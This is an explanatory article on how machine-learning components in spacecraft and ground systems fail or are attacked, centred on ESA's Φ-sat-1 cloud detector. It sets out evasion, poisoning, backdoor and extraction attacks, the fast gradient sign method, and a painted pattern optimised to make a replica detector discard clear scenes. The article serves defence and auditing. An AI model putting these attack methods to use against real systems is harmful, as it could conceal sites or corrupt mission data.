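# Vulnerabilities of machine-learning components in safety-critical space systems

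## Learned models in space systems and how they can fail or be attacked

Spacecraft and their ground stations increasingly rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit software to example data instead of writing out its rules. Such software discards cloudy pictures in orbit, checks telemetry for signs of a fault and, in a few experiments, helps to point the spacecraft. It can fail without any attacker because conditions in orbit differ from the examples. It also has a weakness that hand-written software lacks, since anyone who can influence its data may be able to influence its output. These problems matter most in safety-critical components, meaning those whose failure could result in the loss of the spacecraft or endanger people and other satellites.

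### The parts of a space system

Engineers divide a space mission into segments. The space segment is the spacecraft, which has a payload and a bus. The payload is the equipment that does the mission's work, such as a camera, a scientific sensor or a communications relay. The bus consists of the systems that keep the spacecraft working: solar panels and batteries, radio, computers, and an attitude control system, which measures and adjusts the direction the spacecraft points. The programs that run on the spacecraft's computers are called flight software.

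The ground segment includes the antennas, the control centres from which operators manage the mission, and the networks between them. The user segment is the equipment that receives the service, such as a satellite-navigation receiver. A spacecraft sends telemetry (data about itself) to the ground stations, and operators send it telecommands (instructions).

This layout matters for security because attackers look for the easiest way in. *Cyber Vulnerabilities and Risks of AI Technologies in Space Applications* (Breda, Markova and colleagues, 2022) rates ground infrastructure as the most vulnerable segment and, citing NASA, describes the command path from control centre to spacecraft as the most accessible part of a spacecraft. An intruder can transmit to the satellite directly, take over the ground authority that issues commands, or compromise the networks in between. Updates to a learned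 model can also travel up this path.

### Training, weights and inference

A learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Write it as f(x, w), where x is the input (an image, say, or an hour of battery readings) and w stands for all the weights together, often millions of them. Training is the search for good weights. In the most common form, engineers collect n examples, each an input x<sub>i</sub> with its correct answer y<sub>i</sub>, and choose a loss L that measures how far the model's answer lies from the correct one. A computer then looks for the weights that make the average loss small:

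(1/n) · Σ L(f(x<sub>i</sub>, w), y<sub>i</sub>)

The training algorithm runs the model on a few examples, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats. Inference means using the finished model on new inputs, normally with the weights fixed.

Training does not always require labelled data. A telemetry model can learn from past readings by predicting each one from those before it. In operation, a large gap between the predicted and measured values raises an alarm.

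Engineers do not write the rule that a model learns, and they cannot read it from the model's millions of weights. A model is opaque if the reasons for its output cannot be read from its structure, and explainability is the degree to which people can find those reasons by other means. The loss also contains no information about inputs that are absent from the training examples. A model with an excellent test score may therefore fail badly when operational data differ from training data, a condition called distribution shift. Breda and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as non-deterministic, which is slightly imprecise because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. However, engineers cannot predict the output for an input they have not tried, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all.

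### Where learned models work today

Learned models are most established on the ground, where a person decides whether to act on their output before it affects the spacecraft. Operators have traditionally checked telemetry against fixed limits, which catch only anticipated faults. Learned models could catch unfamiliar ones. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, 2026) finds that such models are currently used to advise operators, not to diagnose faults independently, and that people often overestimate how well they perform. *Artificial intelligence-powered space systems including launch, space, ground and user segments*, a 2026 review by Kumar, Elemasetty and colleagues, describes other ground uses, including pointing antennas, scheduling contacts with satellites and processing the data they send down.

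Learned models on board satellites mostly sort the data that the payload collects. Imaging satellites can record more than they can transmit, and *Space AI* (2025) identifies a clear trend towards running models in orbit to prioritise data where downlink is limited. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, used a neural network to discard cloudy images. Its successor Φ-sat-2, launched in August 2024, has six applications, including ones that turn images into maps, detect and classify ships, compress images and look for anomalies in wildfires and marine ecosystems. Kumar and colleagues highlight developers' ability to write and install new applications on Φ-sat-2 as an advance. This is convenient for the operator, but it also means that the models on board can change after launch, when nobody can test them on the physical satellite in a laboratory.

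Models that control the spacecraft are much rarer. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) lists the flown missions with onboard learning, nearly all of which use it to process images or other payload data. CogniSAT-6, a small satellite that Ubotica launched in March 2024, combines ship detection with dynamic targeting, in which the model's detections help determine where the satellite points. Lupu and colleagues used an image model, trained in orbit, to keep their satellite pointed at the Moon. Neural networks that compute attitude commands directly have also begun to fly. An earlier AI system, NASA's Remote Agent, took charge of the probe Deep Space 1, launched in 1998, but it used symbolic reasoning and planning, with explicit representations that engineers could inspect.

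Beyond these cases, researchers have studied far more uses of learned models than missions have adopted. Learned controllers for landing, re-entry and rocket engines do well in simulation, but Kumar and colleagues report that few of the re-entry and landing algorithms have reached operational use. Shigol and colleagues similarly find that most of the evidence for satellites in general still comes from simulations and testbeds. The most likely harm from a faulty model today is therefore lost data or bad advice rather than loss of a spacecraft, but the risk of losing a spacecraft grows as developers connect models to pointing and propulsion.

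### Five weaknesses

Breda and colleagues define a vulnerability of an AI system as a case where the model performs its task well but can malfunction under specific conditions, whether they arise on their own or an adversary creates them. They list five sources of these vulnerabilities.

The first problem listed is low explainability. The example given is a model that finds particular buildings in satellite images for a defence operator. If the model misses a building, the operator sees only the output and cannot tell whether unusual environmental conditions misled the model or somebody tampered with its data. Explanations help only up to a point, because software can also generate a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Unlike the other problems listed, low explainability does not itself cause errors or give attackers a way in, but it lets errors from any other cause persist unnoticed.

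The paper uses "input data" for manipulation of what goes into the model before deployment, and "data poisoning" for such manipulation after deployment. An attacker doesn't need to transform an input completely or know in detail how the model works. "Mathematical models" covers flaws that come with a chosen design, such as an architecture known to give unreliable or noisy outputs. It also covers replication, in which an adversary reverse-engineers the model to steal it or to plan a malfunction.

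Breda and colleagues say little about the fifth entry, software and hardware interfaces, beyond the words "cyber-physical system". A cyber-physical interface is a point where software takes in physical measurements or drives physical devices. A spacecraft has many, including those with its star trackers, thermometers, thrusters and robotic arms. False measurements can enter the software at these interfaces, and wrong outputs can become physical motion. Elsewhere, the paper gives one such consequence, a mechanical arm that damages another space asset.

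The list comes from a literature review, not from tests on spacecraft, and its categories overlap. It is still a useful inventory once its vocabulary is clarified. The adversarial machine learning taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines poisoning as interference with a model during training. Breda and colleagues use "data poisoning" for manipulation after a model is trained and deployed, which NIST would class as evasion. Below, "poisoning" has NIST's meaning.

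| Entry in Breda and colleagues | Stage or gloss they give | Corresponding term from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Low explainability | "Black-box algorithms" | Opaque model |
| Input data | Training | Poisoning, if corrupted data enter training |
| Data poisoning | Deployment | Evasion, if the model itself stays unchanged |
| Mathematical models | Development | Design flaws; model extraction |
| Software/hardware interfaces | Cyber-physical system | Cyber-physical interface |

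Retraining complicates the boundary between evasion and poisoning. A forged sensor reading that only deceives the current model is evasion, but it becomes poisoning once it enters the training data for the next one. NIST describes detectors that watch industrial plants for attacks and that operators retrain on recent sensor data because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who feeds in suitable false signals during operation can corrupt the next version of the detector so that it misses the real attack later. Satellites may also come to retrain their models during operation. The European Space Agency's OPS-SAT, launched in 2019, has already demonstrated retraining an onboard model with live flight data.

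In *An extended review on cyber vulnerabilities of AI technologies in space applications*, Breda, Markova and colleagues (2023) looked for remedies in technical standards from industries where autonomy is more advanced.

### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and extraction

In an evasion attack, the adversary makes a deployed model produce a wrong output by changing its input without changing the model. In the notation above, x becomes x + δ while w stays the same. The change δ can be too small for a person to notice, but it can also come from a physical object. NIST cites stickers that made a vision model misread road signs.

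Poisoning corrupts the data or process used to train or retrain a model, so the resulting weights are wrong. The attacker may insert or alter training examples, change their labels, or tamper with the training code or the weights. Some poisoning degrades the whole model, which ordinary performance checks usually reveal. Targeted poisoning is far harder to find because it changes the output for only a few chosen inputs.

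A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An attacker typically plants it by poisoning the training data, for example by adding a small patch to some images and relabelling them, so that the model learns to associate the patch with the attacker's preferred answer. The model performs normally on ordinary inputs, so it will pass a standard acceptance test.

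Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or weights without permission. An attacker can do this by sending the model many inputs, recording the outputs, and training a copy on the pairs. NIST notes that extraction is often a step towards another attack, because the attacker can use the copy as a surrogate model to design an evasion attack before using it on the original. This works because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task.

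The term "black box" has two meanings. In the literature on explainability, and in Breda and colleagues, it means an opaque model. In the literature on attacks, it describes an attacker's access. An attacker with black-box access can see only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access knows its architecture and weights. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. A model can be opaque whatever access an attacker has. For example, a neural network with published weights gives every attacker white-box access but remains opaque even to its designers. A simple temperature limit behind a locked interface is intelligible to its owner, though outsiders have only black-box access to it. From here on, "opaque" refers to the model and "black-box" only to an attacker's access.

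*Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, by Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, compiles more than 200 publicly reported satellite incidents from 1962 to 2026. Intrusions into ground systems and interference with navigation signals are growing in that record, but the paper treats attacks on machine learning as a prospective threat, separate from the confirmed categories. The evidence for such attacks on spacecraft is therefore experimental. However, public reporting may miss incidents, and an operator whose opaque model gave a wrong answer might never find out that an attacker had caused it.

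Defences exist for each of these attacks, but they are weaker than what engineers expect from cryptography. NIST points out that the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs of security, so developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and better attacks have broken many of them. For evasion it regards three approaches as the most resilient:

- Adversarial training adds manipulated examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. It usually costs some accuracy on clean inputs.
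- Randomized smoothing takes the most likely answer of the model over noisy versions of an input, which yields a guarantee against changes below a certain size.
- Formal verification proves properties of a network mathematically, though it scales poorly to large ones.

Developers defend against poisoning by controlling access to training data, recording where the data came from, and filtering out suspicious examples. Query limits hinder extraction, but NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around them.

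### What space changes

All of this applies to learned models anywhere. Spacecraft add constraints of their own, and several of them bear directly on the defences.

Spacecraft have limited computing power. Lupu and colleagues note that the main computer of NASA's Perseverance rover, launched in 2020, uses a radiation-hardened processor that runs at 200 MHz with 256 MB of memory. Newer small satellites carry much faster commercial graphics processors, but heat and the power budget still constrain them. Randomized smoothing runs the model many times for each input, which is a serious drain on a satellite relying on its battery in Earth's shadow. Adversarial training is more suitable because its extra computation is done on the ground before launch. Radiation is also a hazard because an energetic particle can flip a stored or processed bit, including the bits that store a model's weights. This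 is called a single-event upset.

Contact with the ground is brief. Lupu and colleagues' satellite flies at about 500 km and circles Earth in about 94 minutes. A single ground station can have it in view for at most 44 of the orbit's 360 degrees, so even a pass directly overhead lasts under twelve minutes. Operators with one station cannot watch a model continuously, and they never see anything that onboard software discards between passes.

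Training data from space are also scarce. A new camera has no pictures from orbit before launch, and telemetry faults are rare, so there are few labelled examples of them. Developers therefore use substitutes. The team behind IPEX, a small NASA satellite launched in 2013, trained one of its image classifiers on four hand-labelled images from a balloon flight, and the classifier still achieved high accuracy. Lupu and colleagues trained their network to imitate DINO, a general-purpose vision model, on about 14.2 million mostly terrestrial images before training it on thermal images from orbit. This borrowing is sensible and probably unavoidable for larger networks, but it increases exposure to poisoning because the spacecraft's developers did not collect those images or train the borrowed model. Lupu and colleagues also used labels uploaded from Earth for onboard training, so the command link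 is another route for poisoning the training data.

Physical repair is rarely possible. Operators can send new software or new weights, but only while the spacecraft's radio, computer and power supply still work. An error that turns the solar panels away from the Sun, or the antenna away from Earth, may prevent the correction from arriving. Designers therefore want a runtime monitor, a separate system that checks the model during operation and can override it or switch to a simpler method. Breda and colleagues recommend a version from the car industry, in which an upper layer takes over when the model's reported uncertainty is too high. This should help when the model is uncertain about an input that no one has tampered with. It offers less protection against evasion, because attackers can optimise an input until the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and a monitor that relies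 on that confidence would miss the error. A check that uses other information, such as data from a second sensor or the laws of orbital motion, is harder to fool in this way.

Many missions share software, so a flaw in a shared component can affect every mission that uses it. NASA's core Flight System is a reusable framework for flight software, and the computer that Lupu and colleagues flew ran a version of the Ubuntu operating system with common open-source packages for robotics and machine learning. Breda and colleagues list open-source software and off-the-shelf hardware among the weaknesses of newer commercial spacecraft, because the products may not follow recommended security practice and buyers have to trust the supplier. Outsiders can find and report flaws in open code, but attackers can also study it and rehearse on their own copy.

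## The cloud detector on Φ-sat-1: errors that leave no trace on the ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) flew Φ-sat-1 as an AI experiment on one of its two FSSCat satellites, each about the size of a shoebox according to ESA's *Artificial Intelligence for Earth observation*. Its hyperspectral camera recorded many narrow bands of visible and infrared light. Clouds cover 66–70% of Earth's surface at any time, according to *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (Du, Doan and colleagues, 2023), so the onboard network had many images to discard.

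### The network and its tests on the ground

*CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) describes the original network, also called CloudScout. Its input is a tile of 512 × 512 pixels, about 30 km on a side, in three spectral bands. Convolutional layers slide small filters across the tile to detect local patterns, a pooling step keeps each filter's strongest response, and the final layers convert those responses into a probability that the tile is cloudy. A tile counts as cloudy if clouds cover at least 70% of it.

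The network runs on the Intel Movidius Myriad 2, a commercial vision chip that passed radiation tests at CERN. It processes one image tile in 325 milliseconds at 1.8 W. Its weights take up 2.1 MB. ESA set a limit of 5 MB for the mission so that operators could replace the network over the slow link from Earth.

The mission required at least 85% accuracy and at most 1.2% false positives. A false positive here is a clear image that the network labels cloudy, which means a good image lost. To make such errors rarer, the developers doubled their cost in the training loss:

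L = −(1/N) · Σ [y log ŷ + 2(1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is 1 for a cloudy tile and 0 for a clear one, and ŷ is the network's probability of cloud. The factor of 2 applies only to clear tiles, so training favours a network that lets some clouds through to keep more of the clear images.

Because the camera was new, the developers took 21,546 images from Sentinel-2, a larger satellite system, and processed them to resemble the new camera's output. They then doubled the set to 43,092 by adding noisy copies. Another company's machine-learning algorithm produced the labels, so CloudScout could repeat that algorithm's mistakes too.

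On the Myriad 2 the network reached 92% accuracy. The table gives each outcome as a share of all images.

| Network's decision | Cloudy image | Clear image |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy: discard | 32.5% | 1.0% |
| Clear: send to Earth | 6.8% | 59.7% |

The 1% false-positive figure is a share of all images. Only 60.7% of the images are clear, so the network would discard about 1.7% of the clear ones. The paper's abstract attributes the results to the test set, but its main text attributes them to all 43,092 images, including 26,834 used for training. If the main text is right, the figures probably make the network look somewhat better than it is. In either case, they come from Sentinel-2 images and provide little evidence of how the network would perform with the new camera.

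### Results in orbit

According to eeNews Europe's *First satellite with AI on board uses Intel chip*, the satellite at first saved every image and recorded the network's decision for each, so that the team on the ground could check them. AIwire (2020) reports that the researchers found the system performing as expected, and ESA's *Cloud mask from Φ-sat-1* (2020) says that the filtering succeeded. *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida et al., 2021) says that the flight demonstrated AI as a reliable and accurate tool for cloud detection. None of these accounts quantifies the errors in orbit.

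The 92% figure cannot fill that gap, because the design had also changed. *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (2025) explains that CloudScout first classified whole images and later became a segmentation network, which labels individual pixels. Giuffrida, Fanucci and their co-authors describe the segmentation version in their account of the mission.

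The initial check was still good practice, because the team can count both kinds of error while the satellite keeps every image. Once filtering begins, the team can count only the cloudy images that were wrongly kept, since clear images that were wrongly discarded never reach the ground.

### Why a wrongly discarded image is an unobserved error

When the filter discards a clear image, operators on the ground receive nothing, just as they do when it discards a cloudy one. They therefore cannot tell from the images they receive how many clear ones the filter discarded. If the filter passes a cloudy image, they can see the error.

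The total number of discarded scenes is weak evidence of how many clear ones the filter loses. Suppose 600 of 1,000 scenes are cloudy and the filter discards 95% of them, or 570. If it also discards 1% of the 400 clear scenes, it loses 4 and discards 574 in total. If that error rate rises to 15%, it loses 60 and discards 630. Operators would see the share of discarded scenes rise from 57% to 63%, which a cloudier week could also cause.

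The losses also tend to concentrate in particular places. Thales Alenia Space's *Onboard real time Machine Learning based cloud detection* (2020) describes a detector that wrongly marked an average of 0.60% of clear pixels as cloud, but more than 10% over one desert area. The training set of fewer than 40 images contained no such landscape. A mission with such a filter could meet its overall error requirement while its users lost a good part of their desert images.

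Retraining can make this worse. The CloudScout developers planned to improve the network during the mission with images from the satellite's camera. If only the images the old filter kept are available, the new training set will lack the scenes that filter wrongly discarded, and the next version cannot learn from them.

### Distribution shift and misplaced confidence

Du and colleagues list reasons why images taken in orbit differ from training images. Hyperspectral cameras are made in small numbers and differ in colour response, resolution and noise, even between two units of the same model. Sensors drift with age, and lighting and weather vary. In one example, a detector trained on Sentinel-2 images missed the clouds in a similarly cloudy image from the Landsat 9 satellite.

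One might hope that the network would at least become less certain on unfamiliar images, but its probability isn't designed to measure familiarity. CloudScout's last step turns two scores, one for each class, into

p(cloudy) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(z<sub>cloudy</sub> − z<sub>clear</sub>)</sup>)

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two class scores. A difference of 4.6 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 99%, whether the training set held thousands of similar images or none. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so they cannot show that an image resembles neither class. The network can therefore wrongly assign a high probability of cloud to bright ice that strongly activates its cloud filters.

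The CloudScout developers' own test on hard cases shows this happening. They chose 24 Sentinel-2 scenes in which snow, ice or salt lakes made clouds difficult to recognise, and the network got eight wrong: it passed six scenes above the 70% cloud-cover threshold and would have discarded two below it. In all eight, it gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 96%. One of the two false positives was an icy view of the Aral Sea with 35% cloud cover, which the network classified as cloudy with 99% probability. A runtime monitor that referred every answer with less than 95% confidence to a person would have picked out three of the 24 scenes, all of which the network had classified correctly. The two false positives came from 16 scenes below the threshold, a rate of 12.5%. The sample is tiny and deliberately difficult, but it makes the 15% in the invented example more plausible.

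Some models do produce less confident outputs after a shift. Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, trained a cloud detector on 76,800 Sentinel-2 tiles, then used it on images from their own satellite. It ranked cloudy images above clear ones at a rate close to chance, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.555, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It missed most of the cloudy images and labelled about 12% of the clear ones cloudy. (The published rates fit a sample of 98 images rather than the stated 128, so they are best taken as approximate.) In a later comparison of 20 images, 17 of this model's adjusted scores lay within 0.02 of the decision threshold. Low confidence would have been a useful warning on that satellite, but the Aral Sea case shows why operators can't rely on it.

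### Telling a fault from an attack

Even if operators recover a clear image that the filter had marked for deletion with 99% confidence, they may not be able to tell from the log what caused the error. Sea ice, a drifting sensor, a corrupted weight, poisoned training data and a deliberate evasion attack can all lead to the same log entry. *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) studies evasion attacks on this type of model.

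The earlier cloud filter on the EO-1 satellite, which Du and colleagues cite as a forerunner, was easier to investigate. It applied thresholds to six spectral bands, so an engineer can repeat the comparisons by hand, see which band gave the wrong result, and check whether anyone has altered a threshold. CloudScout is an opaque model and has no such comparisons. Operators can compare the weights on board with their own copy to look for signs of radiation or tampering, but this check would not reveal a problem with the training data or the input.

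Investigators also need the image, which the filter deletes in normal operation. An attacker who causes false discards therefore removes much of the evidence without extra effort. The practical remedy for both faults and attacks is to keep some of the discarded images, along with the time, location, model version and score for each.

### Auditing the discards

The simplest audit is to send down a random sample of what the filter rejected. If a fraction q of the discards is clear, the probability that n random discards include at least one clear scene is about

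1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

In the invented example, q is 4/574, or 0.7%, for the healthy filter and 60/630, or 9.5%, for the faulty one. With n = 30, the probabilities are about 19% and 95%. The sample adds only about 7% to the 426 images that the healthy filter sends down.

A single clear scene in the sample doesn't prove that the filter has failed, since almost a fifth of audits of a healthy filter would find one. Two or more are much stronger evidence, because they would turn up in fewer than 2% of audits of the healthy filter and about 80% of audits of the faulty one.

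Small audits usually find large failures but often miss small ones. For a 95% chance of recovering at least one of the healthy filter's 4 lost scenes, operators would need to retrieve about 300 of its 574 discards. A random sample can also miss a failure that affects one lake or one port, so it makes sense to sample more heavily over ice, salt and desert, and over the places that matter most to users. Software should not choose the sample by low confidence alone, because the sample would then never include errors like the Aral Sea one.

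Some satellites have too little downlink capacity to send even 30 images. SpIRIT, the satellite that Joukhadar and colleagues used, could send down about 1 MB a day, while a full image took 6–7 MB and a thumbnail about 500 KB. Sending 30 thumbnails would have taken up the whole downlink for about two weeks.

### Validation and updates on later missions

eoPortal's *PhiSat-1 & -2 Nanosatellite Mission* describes a more systematic plan for checking applications on Φsat-2. Developers first download raw images, retrain a model on the ground if necessary, and upload it. They then run the model in orbit and download both its outputs and the images to compare them. In the last stage, routine operation, the satellite sends only the outputs, so developers no longer receive the images they would need to detect a later drift in performance.

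ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025) announced that, after the satellite's nine months of commissioning, users would receive a collection of the calibrated images that its applications process, as well as the applications' outputs. The stated purpose was to help developers build and train applications, but the images should also help outsiders find errors. The satellite's cloud detector has adjustable thresholds and can pass its output to the next application, according to ESA's *AI for cloud detection*. If the detector rejects a clear image, that image may never reach the software that looks for ships or fires. ESA says that the team verifies the detector on board during fine-tuning, but gives no error rates.

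Another Φsat-2 application passed its installation test but gave wrong results on a real image from orbit. Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, built software that learns what normal sea looks like and flags departures such as algal blooms. They trained it on simulated images derived from Sentinel-2. To check the installation, they ran it on a ground replica of the satellite's systems and compared its anomaly scores, which range from 0 to 1, with reference results from ground servers. The scores differed by 0.0006 on average. On the real image, however, the software marked large areas of ordinary sea as anomalous and classified most of them as sediment.

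The developers could see this because they had the image. They found that the simulated images recorded reflectance, the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects, while the real ones held unconverted brightness values that the software had only rescaled to the same range. The new camera also resolved details of 4.75 m, compared with 10–60 m for Sentinel-2. Even with the image and the training data, and no attacker to consider, the developers could only list factors that may have contributed. They retrained the software on real images and report a substantial improvement.

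Joukhadar and colleagues found a way to check a detector without sending down most of its images. The SpIRIT satellite transmitted the model's score with the time and place of each image, and the ground team looked up the cloud cover in a gridded weather reconstruction. The team labelled the image automatically if the surrounding weather was uniform, and a person looked at a thumbnail if it was patchy. Unlike confidence scores, this check is independent of the model, though the reconstruction can be wrong about a single image.

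They first used these labels to calibrate the model, adjusting how its raw scores translate into probabilities and where the threshold lies. Accuracy rose from 42% to 57%, but the AUC stayed at 0.555 because calibration doesn't change the order of the scores. The model would need new weights to tell cloudy images from clear ones reliably.

The team therefore uploaded labels for the ten images on which the model and the weather data disagreed most, and the satellite retrained the model's last layer. On 20 other images, the number of correct answers rose from 2 to 19. The gain was large, but the test was weak because 17 of the 20 images were cloudy, so a model that always answered "cloudy" would have scored 17. It is also puzzling that the retrained model labelled 18 of the test images cloudy, up from 3, when all ten training labels were "clear". Its only error was a clear image to which it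 gave a cloud probability of 1.000. Spacecraft failures ended the mission before the team could test the remaining images.

Where the uplink allows, operators can send new weights instead of labels. Du and colleagues note that ResNet50, a common larger network, takes up 94 MB, far beyond the 5 MB limit on Φ-sat-1. They propose retraining it on the ground and transmitting only the weights that change, as few as 1% of the total. They also demonstrated label-free adaptation on hardware built for satellites. One such method, Tent, adjusts a model to make its predictions on new images more decisive. Because the method optimises confidence, a rise in confidence after such an update is no evidence that the predictions have improved.

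## False inputs in operation: patterns on the ground and forged satellite data

An attacker could try to hide a site from satellite pictures by making a cloud filter discard clear images of it, either by changing the scene itself or by altering the data after the camera has recorded it. One research team designed a painted pattern that a copy of CloudScout mistakes for cloud. Another forged data from NASA satellites so that NASA's software reported forest fires that never happened. The two attacks need different defences because the painted pattern makes the model misread a genuine image, whereas forged data can produce false results even when the software works as intended.

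### The mathematics of evasion

An evasion attack uses nearly the same calculation as training, but the attacker adjusts the input instead of the weights, to increase the loss. If J is the loss on an input x with correct answer y, the gradient of J with respect to the input, ∇<sub>x</sub>J, contains one number for every input value, which in an image means every pixel in every spectral band. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker with white-box access can compute all of them in a single backward pass.

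The attacker also needs a limit on the change δ, since replacing the whole picture would prove nothing. A common limit, written ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε, lets each input value move by at most ε. For small changes, the loss rises by about Σ δ<sub>i</sub>g<sub>i</sub>, where g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient for input i. This sum is largest when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The result is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

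x' = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>J)

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that to get a particular wrong answer t, the attacker computes the loss for t instead and subtracts the step. For a detector with only two answers, cloudy and clear, both versions push the input in the same direction.

Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to change a model's output. Suppose a linear model computes a score s = Σ w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> from 100 inputs, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1, and labels an image "cloudy" if s is above zero. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers the others by 0.02. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the score, so together they add 0.2. A clear image that scored −0.15 now scores 0.05, and the model labels it cloudy.

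Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by 0.02. The attacker's shift grows with the number of inputs n, while the typical shift from noise grows with √n. A CloudScout tile has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 inputs, so in a linear model of that size the attack would shift the score nearly 900 times as much as noise typically would. A model can therefore pass a test with noisy images and still be easy to attack.

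Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be fooled by a one-step change to the input. On pictures of handwritten digits, brightness changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.007, about the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can store, made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

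The method's main advantage is speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method does not look for the smallest change that works, and that taking several smaller steps within the same limit gives better results. A model that withstands the one-step attack may therefore still fail against one that takes several steps.

### Adversarial training and its cost

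Goodfellow and colleagues also used the attack as a defence. In adversarial training, each example enters the loss twice, once clean and once attacked:

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>J))

The training program makes new attacked copies as the weights change, so the copies always target the current version of the model. This reduced the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as the linear example would suggest. The model's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%.

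The attacked copies need a second pass through the network, which roughly doubles the computation for training. A ten-step attack would raise it to about eleven times that of ordinary training. Developers do this work before launch, but Goodfellow and colleagues also enlarged their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, and a larger network needs more memory and computation on the satellite throughout the mission.

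Accuracy on clean inputs may also fall. On the digits it improved, with errors dropping from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%. But digits are an easy task, and NIST's more recent warning of lower accuracy is a safer guide for satellite images.

A model that passes a test against one attack may still be vulnerable to others. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites a finding that models trained against the fast gradient sign method resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones, even though a white-box attacker knows more about the model. The cause is gradient masking, in which training leaves the model with gradients that point in unhelpful directions. An attack that follows those gradients fails, but one prepared on a different model still works. Developers should therefore also test their model with attacks made on other models.

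Adversarial training also prepares a model mainly for the kind of change used in training. Training on small changes to every pixel prepares it poorly for a painted object, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

### A painted pattern that passes for cloud

*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* examines what an attacker could do without access to the satellite or its data. The researchers rebuilt CloudScout from its published description, using 2,052 Sentinel-2 tiles and the coastal aerosol, blue and near-infrared bands. Their version reached 95.07% accuracy with a false-positive rate of 2.46%, about twice the rate ESA allowed for Φ-sat-1. They gave the attacker white-box access, which they consider realistic because CloudScout's developers had published so much about the model and its training data. However, they attacked a replica, so the pattern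 would still have to work on the network that flew.

They wanted a pattern that someone could make from ordinary exterior paint. They measured how 80 paint samples reflect light at different wavelengths, allowed for the spectrum of sunlight, and converted the results to Sentinel-2's 13 bands. Each pixel of the pattern had to be a mixture of these paints. A computer then placed the pattern in 2,000 clear scenes, at random positions and angles and with random changes in brightness, and adjusted the mixtures to reduce a loss with three parts:

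L = Ψ + αΦ + βΩ

Ψ is small when the detector assigns a high probability of cloud. Φ measures how far each mixture is from the nearest single paint, and keeping it small makes the pattern practical to produce. Ω measures how much the pattern stands out from nearby hills or desert in visible light. The constants α and β weight Φ and Ω. Camouflage is possible because the detector relies on the near-infrared band, which people cannot see.

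The researchers tested the patterns on 400 other scenes, all of which the detector had classified as clear.

| Pattern | Clear scenes classified as cloudy | Average cloud probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.05 |
| Any reflectance allowed | 97% | 0.95 |
| Paint mixtures only | 88% | 0.83 |
| Mixtures close to single paints | 81% | 0.75 |
| The same, camouflaged for hills | 72% | 0.70 |
| The same, camouflaged for desert | 63% | 0.61 |

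Each practical requirement weakens the attack, but even the most constrained pattern works on most scenes. The pattern covers less than 4% of the tile, far below the detector's 70% threshold for cloud cover, so the network evidently did not learn to add up cloudy area.

The attacker's main problem is the size of the pattern, which measures 100 × 100 pixels, or 2 km × 2 km at the 20 m resolution of the test images. Airports and solar farms can be larger, according to the paper. On Φ-sat-1, whose tiles are about 30 km wide, the same number of pixels would cover about 34 km². Splitting the pattern up doesn't help, because four smaller squares with the same total area fooled the detector in only 13% of scenes when far apart and 38% when close together.

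The paper's results don't include a plain painted square for comparison. The detector might classify any large, bright square as cloud, so it is unclear how much of the 81% is due to optimising the pattern.

The researchers tried three changes to the detector and optimised a new pattern against each. Doubling the size of the network in two different ways helped little, as the pattern still worked in 62% and 75% of scenes. Using all 13 spectral bands instead of three reduced its success rate to 4%, probably because a paint that resembles cloud in three bands rarely resembles it in the other ten, but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary images. This is a promising defence for satellites that already record many bands, although the onboard computer has to process over four times as much input. The researchers did not test adversarial training, which for this attack would need examples containing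 painted patterns.

### Distance, angle and weather

All these results come from digital simulation, because the researchers could not direct a satellite to photograph a pattern or afford to paint 4 km². Their simulation varies brightness and adds noise, but it does not model the atmosphere. The nearest physical evidence comes from patterns that hide vehicles from cameras on drones and tall buildings.

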